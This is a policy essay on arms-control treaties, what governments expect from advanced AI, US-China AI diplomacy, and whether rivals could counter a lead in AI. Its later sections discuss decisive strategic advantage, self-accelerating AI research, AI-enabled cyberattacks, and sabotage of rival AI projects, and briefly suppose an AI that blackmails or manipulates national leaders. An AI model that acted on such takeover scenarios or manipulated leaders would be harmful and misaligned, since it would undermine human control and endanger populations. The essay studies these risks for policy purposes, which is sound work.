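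The war in Ukraine influenced this judgement. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior member of the Polish parliament's defence committee, said that Ukraine had laid almost three million anti-personnel mines near the border at the start of the invasion, which greatly delayed the Russians. UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* reports her claim without confirming it. If it is true, Ukraine, a member of the treaty since 2006, broke it on an enormous scale.

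Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty while it was fighting Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls this unlawful and says that Ukraine has since made, acquired and used new mines. Ukraine couldn't withdraw during the war, because a member that is at war when its six months' notice ends remains bound until the fighting stops. The rule is meant to keep the ban in force during wars, but it also gives a member that fears an attack a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

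Fear of Russia best explains these withdrawals from the mine ban treaty. Mines had hardly changed since Finland and Poland joined in 2012, but both countries had become more likely to need them. Usefulness is therefore part of the explanation, because the threat of invasion makes mines useful to them. Weak enforcement doesn't explain the withdrawals, since these governments followed the treaty's procedure for leaving instead of cheating. Fear doesn't always lead to withdrawal, however, as Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty.

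Lithuania had already left the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Some of the bombs fail to explode and remain dangerous for years. The withdrawal became final in March 2025 and was the first by any member, as Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) notes. Lithuania's government argued that these weapons were effective against large attacking forces and that it shouldn't deny itself a weapon that Russia was free to use. As with mines, the case combined fear with military value.

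No member of the cluster munitions treaty is confirmed to have used these weapons since 2008, but several states outside it use them. According to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026), Russia and Ukraine still use them, Thailand used them against Cambodia in 2025, and Iran used them against Israel in 2026. The treaty may have restrained its members, but states that expected to need cluster munitions were also less likely to join.

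### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union is the clearest example of a state secretly building up a weapon it had promised to give up. The Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing, making and holding biological weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed at once and served with the United States and Britain as one of the treaty's depositaries. At about the same time, it began a large expansion of its own biological weapons programme, much of it within Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

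The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 after officials found no clear military use for them. Soviet leaders came to the opposite conclusion. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, helped persuade them that the new science of genetic engineering would produce much better weapons and that the country was falling behind. He had a stake in this advice because he wanted funding for Soviet biology. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, described plans to use the weapons in an all-out war. Some specialists think he exaggerated parts of his account.

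Fear also played a part. Many Soviet officials didn't believe the United States had really stopped, and they had no way to check because the treaty didn't provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory but couldn't prove it. Meselson at first found the Soviet explanation plausible, but in the early 1990s he led a team to the city and showed that most of the victims had been downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

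Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued and ordered it to end. Russia then let American and British experts visit some civilian sites but never opened the main military ones. The US government still believes that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

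By the logic of the earlier example with invented numbers, cheating was attractive because the chance of getting caught was low. Even proof of cheating would probably not have led to an American build-up, since the United States considered the weapons useless and did not want to return to them. Weak enforcement therefore made the Soviet programme possible. But enforcement was equally weak for every member, and most did not cheat, so the Soviet belief in the weapons' value and distrust of the United States better explain the decision.

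That belief rested on little battlefield experience. The Soviet leadership accepted great expense and the risk of exposure because of what biological weapons might become. A ban can therefore fail because a government expects a weapon to be valuable, even if it never proves valuable in war.

### Restraint that has lasted

Most states have stayed in these treaties. The mine ban still has 162 members. Human Rights Watch reports that members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines and that 157 members say they have no stockpiles. Three countries joined while the five were leaving, including Lebanon, which joined during an armed conflict. Many other members face no threat of invasion, so they give up little by staying, and their membership is weaker evidence of the ban's strength. Lebanon and Norway are better evidence that a state can accept some military disadvantage.

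Governments accused of using gas still deny it. Syria did so throughout its civil war, and Russia answers each accusation with one of its own. We would expect such denials if there were a taboo, whereas Poland and Finland have been open about mines. But a government that doesn't care about the taboo can also benefit from a denial, because it gives friendly states an excuse to block an investigation or refuse sanctions.

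No major army has openly rebuilt a lethal chemical arsenal. Even the worst recent violators have held back to some extent. Syria relied mainly on chlorine after 2013. Russia has reportedly used irritants and an old choking agent, but no use of nerve agents on the battlefield has been confirmed. Both governments may have feared a stronger reaction from other countries. They may also have seen little to gain from deadlier chemicals, since chlorine was enough to terrify civilians and irritants could drive soldiers from cover.

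Lithuania allows a more direct comparison, because one government has reconsidered its bans on several weapons while facing the same enemy. It has left the treaties banning cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. CNA's *Lithuania moves to end nuclear weapon ban as 'situation getting worse'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the country's parliamentary parties agreed on a plan to lift its constitutional ban on nuclear weapons. Yet Lithuania has stayed in the CWC, as have Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, despite the reports of Russian chemical attacks in Ukraine.

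These governments are willing to abandon restrictions on weapons they consider useful against a Russian invasion, but they don't seem to consider lethal gas useful. We would expect this if chemical weapons have low military usefulness. Stigma may also contribute, but it did not stop Lithuania's parties from reconsidering nuclear weapons. The five states also belong to NATO, whose other members would strongly oppose a new chemical arsenal. The alliance's conventional and nuclear forces also give the five states less reason to want one.

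## What do governments expect to gain from advanced AI?

Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme because of what they thought the weapons might become. Governments now support AI development partly for a similar reason, but their official statements often mix three different expectations.

Governments expect advanced AI to increase economic growth by making workers more productive and speeding up research. They also expect an ordinary military edge, which would let an army fight faster or more cheaply than its opponents, although they could still resist. The third expected gain is decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist the leading country.

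AI can make two rival countries richer at the same time, but only one of them can hold a military lead over the other. A government that mainly wants growth would therefore lose something under a ban even if its rival complied fully. A government that mainly wants a military edge might accept a mutual ban if it feared falling behind. A government that expected AI to give a decisive advantage would have the strongest reason to race, and also the most to fear from a rival that cheated.

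### The United States

In his foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), President Trump calls achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan opens with the claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits" (quoted in Asia Times). In the press release *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable" for both prosperity and security.

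America's AI Action Plan fits a contest for markets and influence better than an attempt to leave rivals helpless, although its goal of "unchallenged" dominance sounds like decisive strategic advantage. The plan is mostly about innovation, data centres and exports. It also compares the AI race to the space race, and the Soviet Union remained a superpower for two decades after the United States reached the Moon first. The plan treats economic benefits as a prize for the winner, though in principle many countries could share them.

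In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the department to build a shared platform from government supercomputers and scientific data. Researchers will use it to train models and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. The order covers fields such as biotechnology, nuclear fusion and semiconductors. The mission's expected gains include faster discovery, more productive workers, plentiful energy and stronger national security. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), it aims to double the productivity and impact of American research.

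In his order launching the Genesis Mission, Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The order does not set a goal of building a weapon or an AI system that outperforms people at everything.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, sent senior officials a strategy memorandum devoted entirely to AI's military gains. His department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, expects AI to redefine military affairs over the next decade and plans to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth ordered seven projects to lead this effort. One will develop AI agents to help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target, and another is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". He also wants the newest commercial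 models in military use within 30 days of their public release.

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what its operators intend. He also told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts with AI suppliers, which would stop the suppliers from imposing narrower limits.

Even so, the advantage Hegseth describes in the memorandum is not decisive. He expects military AI to be "a race for the foreseeable future", in which American forces must keep updating their systems faster than an enemy can adapt. A decisive advantage would end that race, because the enemy could no longer catch up.

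The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) comes closest of the American documents to the third expectation, though the commission only advises Congress and makes no policy. The report's top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition is close to superintelligence. The commission also wanted long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the highest priority for their supplies under defence procurement rules. All 12 members voted to approve the report.

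The recommendation assumes that who gets AGI first matters a great deal, but it does not explain what the winner could do with it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Such a shift can be much smaller than a decisive advantage. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) agreed that American leadership in AGI is vital to the economy and security, but preferred the Apollo programme as a model because it drew on all of society.

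Trump has repeatedly rejected calls to slow AI development. In late September 2026, when several AI executives were urging caution, he vowed never to "stifle" the technology, according to the Associated Press. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution. He acknowledged some bad elements that needed careful handling, but said the United States would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain it, Interfax-Ukraine reports. His main reason in that speech was prosperity, and he said he did not want to destroy AI's enormous potential.

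### China

China's civilian policy focuses on spreading AI through the economy. In a 2017 development plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, described AI as a new focus of international competition and set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its AI Plus policy of August 2025 included targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The policy covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation.

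According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting on highly sophisticated systems and services, while China is betting on practical, manufactured products. This contrast is oversimplified, since Chinese companies also build frontier models and American ones sell everyday tools, but it describes AI Plus well. A country could meet most of these adoption targets with AI that already exists, so the policy is good evidence that China wants growth from AI and weaker evidence that it wants superintelligence.

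In July 2025 China also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which presents AI as a potential public good for all countries. It calls for shared safety standards, joint risk assessment, and help for poorer countries that lack computing power. At the conference in Shanghai where the government released the plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China's government is thus more open to international rules than Trump is. However, the plan also calls for faster innovation and wider use, and does not call on any country to stop developing more capable systems.

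Chinese military documents are more explicit about competition. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Chinese term, usually translated as "intelligentised warfare", means fighting in which AI helps to control weapons, process information and make decisions. Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities at the Communist Party congress in 2022. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a survey of Chinese military writings by the American analyst Elsa Kania, found that some officers expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. They also saw the change as a chance to overtake the United States.

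Overtaking an opponent would still be an ordinary military advantage, although a very valuable one if it decided a war over Taiwan. Officers writing in military journals may also have reasons to exaggerate, such as winning funding for their projects. Their articles show what parts of the armed forces hope for, but not what the leadership would give up in a negotiation.

The American commission sees China's civilian and military aims as connected. It describes Chinese industrial policy as an attempt to dominate key sectors globally, including AI. This is a rival's interpretation, but the American government will treat Chinese growth as a military threat if it acts on it.

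### Britain, Russia and the third expectation

When the British government launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, it cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, which would be worth an average of £47 billion a year over a decade. In a defence review that June, it promised a network by 2027 that would use AI to link sensors and weapons. The government expected economic growth and an ordinary military advantage. Britain can hardly hope for a decisive advantage over the United States or China, but it may fear depending on them. Chatham House (2026) reports that governments are beginning to prioritise "sovereign AI", which they can develop or control at home, and that this is bringing civilian and military AI closer together.

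President Vladimir Putin made the plainest claim of the third kind in September 2017, when he told Russian schoolchildren and students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. The remark was not tied to any programme, and Russia has since fallen far behind. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) puts Russia in the worst position of the major powers, lagging in chips, data centres and models.

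| Document or statement | Economic growth | Military edge | Decisive strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan (2025) | Yes | Yes | Not claimed, though it seeks "unchallenged" dominance |
| Genesis Mission order (2025) | Yes | Yes, as part of national security | No |
| US defence strategy (2026) | In passing | Yes | No |
| US congressional commission (2024) | Implied | Implied | Implied at most |
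| China's AI Plus policy (2025) | Yes | No | No |
| China's defence white paper (2019) | No | Yes | No |
| British plans (2025) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Putin's remark (2017) | No | No | Yes |

Governments might expect a decisive advantage without writing it down, since announcing that aim would alarm and perhaps provoke rivals. Public documents are therefore better evidence that governments expect economic growth and an ordinary military edge than that they don't expect a decisive advantage. The sceptical argument does not depend on that third expectation, because states that want advanced AI only for growth and an ordinary military edge still value it much more than the great powers valued gas.

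Recent wars partly support the expectation that AI will provide a military edge. Ferguson writes that drones now cause 70–80% of Russian casualties in Ukraine and that Ukrainian forces rely heavily on AI to find targets. He argues that no human organisation can manage hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, and that uncrewed weapons can be smaller, faster and cheaper. Gas probably caused less than 5% of casualties on the Western Front. This comparison overstates AI's contribution, because people still pilot many of the drones. Ferguson also invests in AI companies. Even so, commanders already have a widely used weapon that they expect AI to improve, whereas decades of research on gas never overcame masks and protective suits.

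### The economic stakes

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, the four companies planned to increase their capital spending by 77% in a single year. Not all of that money is for AI, but data centres account for much of it. The $725 billion total is roughly 20 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, wrote that it would draw on the "hundreds of billions" that companies were putting into American AI.

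Revenue is much smaller but growing fast. In August 2026, Reuters, citing a single unnamed source, reported that Anthropic was earning more than $65 billion a year at its latest monthly rate, and The Business Times put OpenAI above $40 billion. The two leading developers' combined sales were about a seventh of the four technology companies' planned spending. Cloud companies also earn money from AI, so the gap doesn't measure losses, but investors are paying for gains that have not yet arrived.

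Chemical warfare agents have almost no comparable civilian value. Nerve agents such as sarin have no significant commercial use. Doctors have used small amounts of a chemical relative of mustard gas to treat some cancers. For research, medicine and protection, the CWC lets each member hold at most one tonne in total of the chemicals it restricts most tightly. Chlorine and phosgene are important to industry, but the treaty let members keep using them for peaceful purposes, so it cost their economies little.

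Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law, makes the same contrast in an essay for the Hoover Institution. Inspectors could identify, count and destroy chemical agents, but AI is a collection of technologies that civilian industries develop and armies adapt. Her other reason for expecting bans to fail is that once a technology becomes central to military power, "efforts to ban it usually collapse". She gives no count to support this, but it agrees with Crootof's findings on failed bans.

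Civilian benefits make a ban less attractive, as the earlier example of two rivals with invented numbers shows. In that example, a state that arms alone gains *a*, each side loses *c* in a race, and both get 0 under a ban. Now let *g* be the civilian benefit that a state gets from developing the technology, whatever its rival does. If both develop it, each gets *g* − *c*, so they prefer a ban only if *c* is greater than *g*. For a weapon without civilian uses, *g* is zero, so they prefer a ban if a race would cause them any loss.

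Civilian value also makes cheating more tempting. A cheater who escapes detection gets *a* + *g*, and one who is caught gets *g* − *c* once both sides return to the race. If *p* is the chance of detection, a side does better by cheating whenever *p* is below (*a* + *g*)/(*a* + *c*). With the nuclear-like numbers of 100 for *a* and 20 for *c*, that threshold is 5/6, or 83%, when *g* is zero. It rises to 92% if *g* is 10. If *g* is 20, it reaches 100%, and neither side gains anything from the ban even if both comply.

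Growth therefore raises *g*, while a military edge or a decisive advantage raises *a*. The White House claims that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will collect the economic benefits. On that view, growth also raises *a*, because part of it goes to whoever is ahead.

*g* should include only the extra benefit from AI that a ban would prohibit. If existing AI can provide most of the growth, a ban sacrifices much less. The Council on Foreign Relations gives some reason to think it might, arguing that the United States and China will not necessarily gain the most from AI just because they lead in frontier models. China's adoption targets fit this view, but the Genesis Mission fits it less well, since Trump hopes for discoveries that current methods have not produced. Nobody knows how much of the benefit will come from existing AI and how much from future systems. A government that expects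 most of it to come from future systems will think even a narrow ban gives up a lot.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

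- It will monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them too.
- A committee of independent board members will receive the findings and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

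Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government auditor or common testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

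The accord does not require a company to stop at any level of ability. Its signatories promised to check their systems as they build them, and a company that followed every step could still build superintelligence. The accord might slow a release if an auditor found a serious fault.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. The administration uses the new term for AI in general, which makes it harder to distinguish systems far beyond human ability from other AI. A ban on those systems would need a separate name for them.

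### The dialogue between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI during trade consultations that month, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents after Xi visited Washington. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

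In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a speech reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said that each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in charge of decisions. These measures help both countries and require little of either, as did the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Washington and Moscow agreed on the first limits to their nuclear arsenals nine years later, so an early channel can come before restraint, but both arsenals grew in the meantime.

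When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes a little further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden, which covered human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described the meeting in more general terms. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes its report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

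This is the closest either government has come to giving something up, but Bessent's account leaves unclear what counts as a major operation and how much a human has to do. An officer who approves an AI system's plan in a few seconds might satisfy the pledge. Most commanders also want to decide for themselves when to start a war, so they lose little by promising to. The pledge restricts one use of AI and leaves both countries free to build whatever systems they like.

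Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The United States is therefore trying to limit the AI China can build without limiting itself. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips and export controls among the main unresolved disputes.

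The governments also differ on international rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety at the same summit where Trump opposed global regulation. Xi's position may be sincere, but China is behind in chips and would benefit from rules that constrained the leading country. He has not offered to halt Chinese development if the United States does the same, so nobody has tested how much China would give up.

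In June, Ferguson predicted that the two countries might cooperate to keep AI from starting a war by accident or helping terrorists, but that neither was likely to accept any limits on developing AGI. His reasons were the value of the technology and the difficulty of verification, since governments can hide software and would fear that inspectors might steal or sabotage it. By late November, both governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep people involved in major military decisions, but neither had renounced any AI system or agreed to limit how capable its AI could become.

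## Could a rival counter a lead in AI?

Gas was of little use to the strongest armies mainly because masks and suits protected their opponents. If a state could protect itself as cheaply against a rival's lead in AI, governments would gain less by being ahead and would have less to fear from a rival that cheated on a ban. Some writers on AI strategy think no such protection exists and expect the first country with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

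### How a lead could become decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems can carry out AI research without human help. In its example, 10,000 copies of an AI system work around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, the leading country would get through a decade of AI development in a year. A rival that had started a few months behind would soon be years behind.

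The leader would then turn its better AI into power over other countries. With what Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance", it could use new cyberweapons or drones to overwhelm a rival's infrastructure and conventional forces, but it would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it would not have to fear those either, perhaps because its AI could find every missile submarine and mobile launcher. The leader could also pull ahead economically by replacing skilled workers with AI agents. Its output would then depend more on how many AI chips it had than on its population.

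By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. There was much less evidence that the speed-up could sustain itself or give one country an overwhelming cyberweapon, and no evidence that AI could disarm a nuclear power.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff used chatbots until 2025 for tasks such as writing short pieces of code, which they copied into their files. AI agents then began to write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files at a time. By Anthropic's count, each engineer merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company compared its models with human researchers at making decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Willison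 (2026), a software developer, reproduces on his blog an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

These companies have an interest in appearing to be ahead. Most of their figures also measure how much researchers use AI or how much code they produce, not how much faster the research goes.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The feedback works as follows:

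1. Better algorithms make AI more capable. When algorithms become 1% more efficient, meaning that they need 1% less computing power for the same result, AI gains about 0.065 points on the index.
2. More capable AI adds to research effort. If each point adds 15%, then 0.065 points add about 1%.
3. More research effort improves the algorithms. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the economists assume that 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient.

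The third step brings the process back to where it started, so 15% per point is just enough for it to sustain itself. Above that, progress speeds up by itself, and below that, it fades unless people add more staff or chips.

To estimate the current figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI was doing little for programmers' productivity. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% a point, well short of 15%. The economists think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. They also cite a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would work out to 2% to 4% a point.

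The 15% threshold is uncertain. It uses a 2024 estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training become three times as efficient each year. A newer estimate, which covers every stage, is ten times a year. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% figure. However, research effort has probably grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. In a METR note (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Newer models also seem to add more to research than older ones did, so the 9% figure is probably rising.

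Several things could stop an acceleration after it begins. AI researchers need computing power for their experiments, so adding researchers without adding chips may achieve little. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

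In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit and leave the rest to people. METR saw a similar pattern in a test reported by The Decoder, in which it gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already made the training 33 times faster, and the agents found only small further improvements. The test was unusually hard because the program was already so well optimised, but a laboratory that had automated its research would soon face the same difficulty.

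The acceleration might also be limited to some tasks. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A laboratory could therefore have AI that excels at making algorithms faster but is no better than its rivals' at planning a war or running a factory. Cyberattacks are a worrying exception, because a computer can usually check whether a break-in succeeded.

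### Cyberattacks and nuclear arsenals

Cyberweapons are one way the leader might gain subnuclear dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that only states and highly skilled hackers could carry out sophisticated attacks on infrastructure such as power grids. They forecast, without test results, that AI would search for weaknesses continuously, adapt to defences and attack many targets at once. Even so, breaking into a few power stations falls far short of disabling a country.

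A strategic monopoly would be harder still to achieve. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that one is very unlikely. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to stop nearly all its weapons at once, without ever being able to fully rehearse the operation. Even without advanced AI, the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Invading a nuclear power would be too dangerous as long as some of the attacker's cities remained vulnerable, however good the attacker's drones were.

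A nuclear arsenal is therefore the most dependable counter to a lead in AI, at least against conquest, and all the leading AI powers either have nuclear weapons or are allied to a country that does. Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI could blackmail or manipulate a country's leaders. A nuclear arsenal also doesn't stop the country ahead in AI from growing richer, and it is a poor reply to smaller attacks. American officials doubted in the 1970s that a nuclear threat would deter a limited gas attack, and the same doubt would apply to a nuclear threat meant to deter a cyberattack on some power stations.

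### Following, copying and stealing

Rivals could also try to stay close behind the leader. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. A follower has an easier task because it knows which approaches have worked and can train its model on answers from the leader's model. It still needs chips and data centres worth billions of dollars.

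The four-month figure may understate the real gap, because outsiders can compare only the models that companies release, and a laboratory can use a better one internally for months. A four-month lag also matters more when progress is faster. If research became ten times faster, the leader would make as much progress in four months as it now makes in more than three years.

Critics of *Superintelligence Strategy* have argued that the small gap between the United States and China makes it doubtful that either could get far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a country that automated its research could leap ahead even from a small lead. This could happen only if the feedback becomes much stronger than Cunningham and colleagues estimate it is now. Fast following is therefore a good counter at the present pace, but it would work poorly if a country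 leapt ahead in this way, which is the scenario that worries strategists most.

Stealing a model is much cheaper than training one. A trained model is a set of files, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as so lax that a well-resourced state could get what it wanted. Espionage helped the Soviet Union catch up with the United States in nuclear weapons. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested four years after the American one, was close to a copy. But a thief gets only one version of a model and must have enough chips to run it. The thief will fall behind again when the leader trains a better model, unless it can steal that too or use the stolen one to speed up its own research. Successful thefts may also stay secret, so outsiders can't judge how reliable theft is as a counter.

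### Defending with AI

AI can also defend against AI. Ferguson argues that only AI-enabled defences could react quickly enough to an attack by 10,000 drones. In cyber defence, the owner of a program can use AI to search it for flaws before an enemy does. The owner has some advantages over the enemy, including full access to the code and the ability to fix flaws.

Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless think that attackers have the advantage against power grids and water systems. Operators may leave known flaws in their software for years because they cannot interrupt the service or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. The defender has to repair every flaw, since an attacker needs to find only one. Software that gets frequent updates, such as a web browser, is much safer. A country could reduce its vulnerability by replacing old systems, but this would take years and a lot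 of money.

Other defences might need no AI. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) expects countries to respond to military uses of AI as they have to earlier inventions. In Ukraine, for example, both armies learned to jam the radio signals that control drones, so operators began to steer them through long optical fibres, which now cover fields there. The measures Fearon recommends for protecting nuclear weapons are similarly low-tech. But these responses work against particular weapons, and a country with much better AI might invent new weapons faster than its rivals could adapt.

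### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to sabotage any project that might give another country a strategic monopoly, or that might produce an AI nobody could control. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A worried government would begin with espionage and covert interference with training, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres or threaten wider hostilities only if these failed. Knowing this, no government would try for a monopoly.

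The main argument for MAIM is that sabotage is cheap compared with protection. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that putting a huge data centre deep underground would multiply its construction time by three to five and raise its total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default.

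Deterrence requires that a government know what would provoke an attack and that its rival be able to see when that line is crossed. One red line Hendrycks has suggested is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that AI takes over research gradually, so there is no clear moment to act. A rival would also struggle to tell from outside how far the process had gone, and by the time it was sure, it might be too late. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that countries would find it harder to follow one another's progress than the proposal assumes.

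Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on American infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit is. But a government would certainly notice a cyberattack that blacked out its country, whereas it may never learn that a rival's laboratory has crossed a red line.

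Abecassis's other main objection is that sabotage would only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to an undamaged copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the policy simulations he has seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never stopped them, though he admits the sample is small.

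The threat of a delay may not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a government that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. The threat would therefore need to include further punishment, which would make it more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even if it only slows a rival down and pushes both sides towards inspections.

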